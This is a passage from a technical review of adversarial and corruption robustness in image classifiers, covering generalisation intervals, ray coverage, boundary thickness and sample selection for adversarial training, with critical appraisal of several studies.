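In the AugMix comparison, adversarial training was barely better than standard training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that earlier tests had used the wrong budget. A budget of 8 levels lowers clean accuracy so much that the network starts from a lower base on corrupted images. With a budget of about 1 level, or 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, adversarial training was a strong defence against corruptions. A version that limits the change in a network's internal features instead of the pixels scored about 84% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with about 74% for standard training. Combining it with AugMix raised the score to almost 90%, so the two methods seem to cover different changes.

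Kireev and colleagues also found that if every training image has Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the network can do well at that noise level and worse at lower ones. Geometry helps explain this. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, so the noisy copies form a thin shell around each image. Noise with half that standard deviation has a length of about 2.8, and the network was trained on no copies at that distance. Training on the outer part of a neighbourhood therefore doesn't always make the network robust closer to the example. Adding noise to only half of the images largely solves the problem.

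### How far protection spreads

Training on a neighbourhood can protect a network well outside it. Adversarial training made the ImageNet network more robust even in norms it didn't use, and a Euclidean budget of 0.1 helped against corruptions, most of which change an image far more. Other results suggest that robustness can be confined to what training covered. Robustness to limited changes in every pixel didn't protect the MNIST network from larger changes to a few pixels, training on noise made networks worse on fog, and augmentations lost much of their benefit on corruptions unlike them.

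The conflict is smaller than it looks, because pixel distance is a poor guide to which changes a network can withstand. In the earlier linear example, random noise had to be fifty-five times as long as an attack to do the same damage, so a classifier that can withstand the worst step of length 0.1 will withstand most random noise of length 5.5. But fog makes one large, coordinated change at low frequencies, and training with a small perturbation budget doesn't prepare a network for that.

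What the network learned to ignore is probably a better guide to its robustness than distance. A network that ignores fine detail will tolerate many changes to fine detail, including some that training never produced, but it may be worse at handling all other changes. This fits the frequency analysis, the correlation that Mintun and colleagues found in feature space, and the earlier experiment in which training on crops helped a network recognise rotated photographs.

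*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of 36 image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The classifiers faced random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and artistic renditions. The attacks had no budget and did not search for weaknesses in the particular network. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change.

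The average success rate fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On the fitted line for data, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the rate only from about 36% to 23%. Larger networks tended to be trained on more data, so the two trends are not independent. The success rate was 10.3% for the most robust network, a version of DINOv2 trained on a dataset less than a hundredth the size of the largest. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to the careful selection of its training images. Adding ordinary images therefore seems an inefficient way to gain robustness to unusual changes, unless the images are well chosen.

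The same study tested how far protection spreads by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks for three epochs, with semi-transparent geometric masks drawn over half of the images. The networks became more robust to masks with new arrangements of shapes, but not to masks in new colours. By contrast, six people taking a ten-class test stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest masks.

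## Measuring and enlarging the covered region in trained networks

Accuracy under attack or corruption measures how often a network fails on test images, but not how far its correct predictions extend around a given training example, or in which directions. *Neural Expansion* (October 2026) measured this for several kinds of network, then tried to enlarge the correctly predicted region during training to see whether accuracy would rise.

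### Generalisation intervals

Salman, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks*, introduced the generalisation interval, which is how far one can move from an input in a given direction before the predicted class changes. For a network that gives each class $i$ a score $f^i$, an input $x_0$ of class $y$ and a direction $d$, the 2026 study defines it as

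$$\mathrm{GI}(x_0, d) = \sup\Big\{a > 0 : f^y(x_0+td) > \max_{i \ne y} f^i(x_0+td) \text{ for all } t \in [0,a]\Big\}.$$

The ray coverage of $x_0$ is the set of points that lie within the interval in their own direction. It includes a point only if the network predicts class $y$ all along the straight line from $x_0$ to that point. If the line crosses a strip of another class, points beyond the strip lie outside the ray coverage, even those the network labels correctly.

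For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3,4), the interval depends strongly on direction. At a point with a score margin of 0.4, the interval is 0.08 in the direction that lowers the score fastest, 4 in a direction that lowers it by 0.1 per unit of distance, and infinite in a direction parallel to the boundary.

The main theorem in *Neural Expansion* generalises this calculation to networks:

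$$\mathrm{GI}(x_0, d) \ge \frac{q_0 - \delta}{\|J d\|_1}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the margin, the score of the right class minus the highest other score. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of every score with respect to every input coordinate, so $Jd$ gives the rate at which each score changes in direction $d$. $\delta$ is an upper bound on how far the scores depart from straight lines along the way. A large margin lengthens the interval and high sensitivity shortens it. The bound on the interval does not account for whether a change helps or hurts, so in the linear example it gives 0.08 in the direction that raises the score fastest, where the true interval is infinite.

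Trained networks are insensitive to changes in most input directions. One study split the input space into perpendicular directions and measured the sensitivity of the last hidden layer to each. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input coordinates, only 10 to 15 directions had a sensitivity clearly above zero. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) had already found that a network's overall sensitivity near the data can predict how well it generalises. The later study adds a breakdown by direction.

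In a fully connected network for MNIST, training increased the average interval across these directions from about 7 after one pass through the data to about 11.5 after 50. The intervals grew in the insensitive directions but shrank in the most sensitive ones, which are the directions an attack uses. The five most sensitive directions often accounted for 80% to 95% of the loss gradient, but only 20% to 40% of the difference between two real images. The average interval can grow while the network becomes easier to attack, because the smallest change that can flip a prediction is as long as the shortest interval.

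The theorem probably doesn't explain the longest intervals. In the insensitive directions, the network's response stayed close to linear for a distance of about 1.2, roughly a tenth of the average interval. Further out, $\delta$ may exceed the margin, in which case the bound gives no guarantee. The measured intervals don't depend on the theorem, because the program moves along each line in small steps and checks the network's actual prediction.

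### Coverage before and after training

The team then measured how often a network's prediction stays the same along a straight line from a training image to a test image. For each network, they took 100 test images and drew lines from each one to training images of its predicted class. For comparison, they also drew lines to training images of other classes and counted those along which the network predicted the test image's class all the way.

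| Share of lines that stay in the predicted class | Same class, untrained | Same class, trained | Other classes, untrained | Other classes, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 46.8% | 88.9% | 30.6% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 35.6% | 96.3% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 32.3% | 88.5% | 34.6% | 1.0% |

The rise in same-class coverage is large and reproducible. Across five random seeds, the trained fully connected network ended with coverage between 88.8% and 89.0%. The lines are long, with a median length of 17.9 on MNIST for pixel values between −1 and 1. They extend well beyond the training balls in the volume argument, which fits the earlier evidence that networks are often correct outside those balls.

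The figures for other classes are less informative than they look, because near-zero values follow almost automatically once a network has learned its training labels. A line counted in them ends at a training image that the network has put in the wrong class, so the figure can't exceed the share of training images misclassified in this way. If a network gets 10% of its training images wrong and spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, the limit is about 1.1%.

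High coverage doesn't require learning either. Before training, same-class coverage in the fully connected MNIST network ranged from 13% to 99.96%, depending on the random initial weights. The highest values probably occur because a network that assigns nearly every image to one class will keep nearly every line within that class.

Other studies have found that class regions are large and connected. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed within the "ship" class, and that paths made of several straight segments within the class joined every pair. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) searches for such paths by trying the straight line and bending it where it leaves the region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*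 (2026) tests for holes by checking whether a loop drawn inside a region can be filled in without leaving it. It also notes that a region can be large and connected even though images with a different predicted label lie very close to natural ones.

Coverage also doesn't show that a prediction is right. The lines run to training images of the class that the network predicts, and misclassified test images had high coverage too. When the team attacked the MNIST network, coverage was 84% to 87% for the altered images that it still classified correctly and 91% to 95% for those that fooled it. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 64% to 69% for the correctly classified images and 40% to 58% for those that fooled the network. The team concludes that ray coverage is how networks classify, whether correctly or not. A more modest conclusion is that straight lines usually stay inside a class region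 when both ends are in it. This describes the region's shape but doesn't show whether the test image belongs there.

### The width of the region

A line that stays in one class might still run through a very thin region of that class. To check, the team took 100 covered lines in each of two convolutional networks and moved away from five points on each line in 20 random perpendicular directions. The median distance to a change of class was 23.1 on MNIST (1.39 times the length of the line) and 15.4 on Fashion-MNIST (1.01 times the length).

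The region is therefore wide in typical directions. But random sampling seldom finds the directions in which the boundary is close, as in the earlier comparison of noise and attacks. For a linear classifier with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, a boundary 0.8 away by the shortest route would typically be about 23 away in a random direction. The test rules out a region that is narrow on all sides, but the boundary could still be close on one side.

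### Random labels

Training the fully connected MNIST network on random labels reduced ray coverage to between 17% and 24%. This suggests that high coverage depends on real structure in the data. Imperfect training may explain part of the drop, because a misclassified training image has an interval of zero.

Salman and colleagues found no such drop between pairs of training images. They trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, once with real labels and once with random ones. The networks fitted both sets almost perfectly, but accuracy on new digits was about 90% with real labels and 10% with random ones. Intervals between training images with the same label were nearly identical in the two cases, and results on CIFAR-10 were similar. However, intervals were much shorter under random labels along lines joining the midpoints of the sides of a triangle formed by three images with the same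 label.

Straight lines between training images can therefore stay in one class even when the network has learned nothing that carries over to new images. Lines from training images to test images better distinguish such a network from one that generalises.

### An attempt to enlarge the region

To test whether coverage affects accuracy, the *Neural Expansion* team added a second term to the training loss. For each training image $x$, the program takes a step of length $0.08\|x\|$ (about 2 on MNIST) in a random direction $u$. It then computes the margin $m$ at the new point $x'$. The network trains with one of three losses, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on $x$:

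$$\begin{aligned}
\text{control:}\quad & \ell \\
\text{expand:}\quad & \ell + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \tau - m(x')\big) \\
\text{restrict:}\quad & \ell + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \tau + m(x')\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The expanding loss trains the network to give the right answer at $x'$ with a margin of at least $\tau$, and the restricting loss trains it to give a wrong answer with the same margin. The team set $\tau$ to 2.5, about the average margin in a network they had already trained. They trained each version for ten passes with three random seeds.

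| Network and loss | Test accuracy | Ray coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, control | 87.4% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, expand | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| MNIST, restrict | 75.2% | 60.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, control | 85.3% | 73.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, expand | 86.4% | 74.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, restrict | 77.9% | 54.3% |

Accuracy and coverage moved in the same direction in every comparison, and the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. The team interprets this as support for a causal link between coverage and generalisation.

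### Does coverage cause accuracy?

The baselines are weak. Ordinary MNIST networks in earlier sections reached about 99% accuracy, and the same fully connected design reached 91.7% after ten passes elsewhere in the study. A network at 87.4% can still learn a lot from its training images, so anything that speeds up learning will raise its test accuracy.

The extra loss could produce the gain without enlarging the covered region. By the same geometry as in the width test, a random step of length 2 moves the image only about 0.07 along any given direction, so the network's scores at $x'$ are probably close to those at $x$. The extra loss then works much like a second loss on the original image that favours a larger margin. It also amounts to training on noisy copies, which for linear models acts as a penalty on large weights. Either effect could explain a gain of one or two points.

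The results on Fashion-MNIST fit these explanations better than the causal one. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but coverage rose by only 0.5, less than its standard deviation across seeds. The team also measured coverage along lines between pairs of training images. Salman and colleagues found no difference between real and random labels on such lines.

The restricting loss is contradictory because it trains the network to give one label at $x$ and a different label at a point it can barely distinguish from $x$. On MNIST, the network reached only 73.9% accuracy on its own training images, slightly below its test accuracy. The loss had prevented it from learning the task, so the result doesn't show that a network that fits its training data well but covers a smaller region would generalise worse.

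The proof accompanying the experiment pairs each new input with a training example of the same class. It assumes that the prediction is right within the interval and wrong everywhere beyond it along the line. Under this assumption, the error rate is the probability that a new input lies beyond the interval, so longer intervals can't raise it.

The result depends mostly on the assumption, as a counterexample in the paper shows. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, all belong to the positive class, and the only training example is at 0. A model that is wrong only between 1 and 2 has an interval of 1 and an error rate of one third. A model that is wrong everywhere above 1 has the same interval but an error rate of two thirds. A model with a longer interval can even have a higher error rate. If it is wrong everywhere above 1.5, its interval is 1.5, but its error rate is one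 half, which is higher than the first model's.

Each same-class line ends at a test image, which is in the predicted class by construction, so any line that starts in that class but doesn't stay in it must leave and re-enter it. The paper's plots show such lines crossing several classes.

A stronger experiment would start from networks well trained on photographs as well as digits, and give every version the same amount of computation. The most important control would apply the same extra loss with a step of length zero. If the gain were the same, it would come from the margin, not the neighbourhood. Other versions could replace the random step with a crop or shift, or with an adversarial step of the same length. The experiment would compare networks at equal training accuracy, measure coverage on lines to test images, and report robust accuracy, which the study leaves out. If coverage matters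 in itself, it should predict accuracy across all these versions.

### Boundary volume and thickness

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimated how much decision boundary lies near the training data, instead of measuring the region inside the boundary. They picked random points close to training images and took one very small adversarial step from each. The share of points whose predicted class changes is roughly proportional to the area of boundary nearby, and a smaller area suggests a simpler function.

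They trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout. In convolutional networks, the boundary area near the training data was smallest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. In fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets and optimisers. However, the boundary area around points halfway between classes generally grew with dropout in the convolutional networks, even as accuracy improved.

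A boundary can also be abrupt or gradual. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, draw a line from a training image $x_r$ to an adversarial version $x_s$ that the network puts in another class. If $g$ is the probability of the first class minus that of the second, the boundary thickness is

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt\right],$$

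where $x(t)$ moves along the line. With their settings of $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, this is the length of the stretch on which the first class leads by less than 75 percentage points.

For the linear classifier with weights (3,4) and a logistic output, the lead reaches 75 points at a score of 1.95, so the thickness is $1.95/5 = 0.39$. Doubling the weights halves the thickness to 0.19 but leaves the boundary and every generalisation interval unchanged, so thickness depends on the scale of the weights, unlike the intervals.

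Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, mixup gave thicker boundaries than standard training, which gave thicker ones than training without weight decay. Accuracy on corrupted images followed the same order. They also varied the learning rate, two weight penalties, early stopping and a form of masking in adversarial training. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test, meaning less robust overfitting. The average distance to the boundary did not distinguish these networks.

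They then tried to thicken the boundary with noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces one of the two blended images with pure noise, labelled as its own class, "none". On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy under a 20-step attack that changed pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels rose from 2.0% to 11.7%, so the network still misclassified most attacked images. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 6 points and accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points.

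### Estimating accuracy from neighbours

Neighbourhoods can also help judge a network on new, unlabelled data. A common method compares networks by their average confidence, but a network can be very confident and wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, replace the network's confidence on each test image with a weighted average of its confidence on other test images that it assigns to the same class. Images whose outputs are more similar to the original image's output get more weight.

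In one example, a network misclassified an image with 99.1% confidence. Its confidence on four neighbours was 20.7%, 21.7%, 72.1% and 52.5%, and the weighted average was 43.1%. A second network classified the image correctly with only 24.5% confidence, and including its neighbours raised the score to 83.9%.

The team tested this on 140 ImageNet classifiers by checking how closely each score's ranking of the networks matched the ranking by true accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, using neighbours raised the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.74 for average confidence, and from 0.81 to 0.93 for a score that also checks whether the prediction stays the same after a transformation such as rotation. Neighbours made little difference on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the original data. The method helps to rank different networks on one dataset, but the team found no noticeable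 improvement when using it to compare one network's accuracy across datasets.

The neighbours here are images that the network treats alike, so they may not look alike to a person. If a network is consistently and confidently wrong about a whole group of images, its predictions for the neighbours will agree with the wrong prediction, just as misclassified images can have high ray coverage.

### Choosing which examples to attack

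Measurements around an example can also guide training. One way to make adversarial training cheaper is to search around only some of the images. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, choose the images around which the network's output changes fastest. They make one augmented copy $\tilde x$ of each image, with random flips, shifts, changes of shape and erased patches, and compute

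$$s = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde x)\|}{\|x - \tilde x\| + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 20% or 30% of images in each batch with the highest scores get an adversarial attack, and the rest stay unaltered. The reason for not selecting by margin is the one behind the interval bound: an image can have a large margin and still be close to the boundary if the scores change steeply around it.

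The table shows results for a PreAct ResNet-18 under a 50-step attack of 8 brightness levels, when 30% of the images get an attack.

| Dataset and measure | All images attacked | 30% chosen at random | 30% chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 73.9% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 36.1% | 31.0% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 43.5% | 42.1% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 14.2% | 8.7% | 18.7% |
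| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 37.2% | 30.8% | 40.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 8.8% | 7.8% | 13.7% |

Choosing images by score beat choosing them at random on every measure, which is good evidence that the score identifies useful images. It also beat attacking every image, but that baseline is weak. In the robust-alignment study, a similar ResNet-18 with the same kind of adversarial training reached 82.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 46.7% under a stronger set of attacks. Part of the advantage over attacking every image may come from faster learning, since most images are easier to fit when left unaltered.

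With 20% of the images attacked, training time fell from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes on CIFAR-100 but only from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of the same size.

Asante and colleagues also prove that the score never exceeds the steepest change in the network's output within a small ball around the image. The proof assumes the augmented copy lies inside that ball. A flip or an erased patch usually changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels, so most of the copies used in the experiments would fall outside a ball of the size the attack uses. The link between stability under augmentation and vulnerability to attack therefore rests on the experiments. These used only projected gradient attacks, so they may overstate the networks' robustness.
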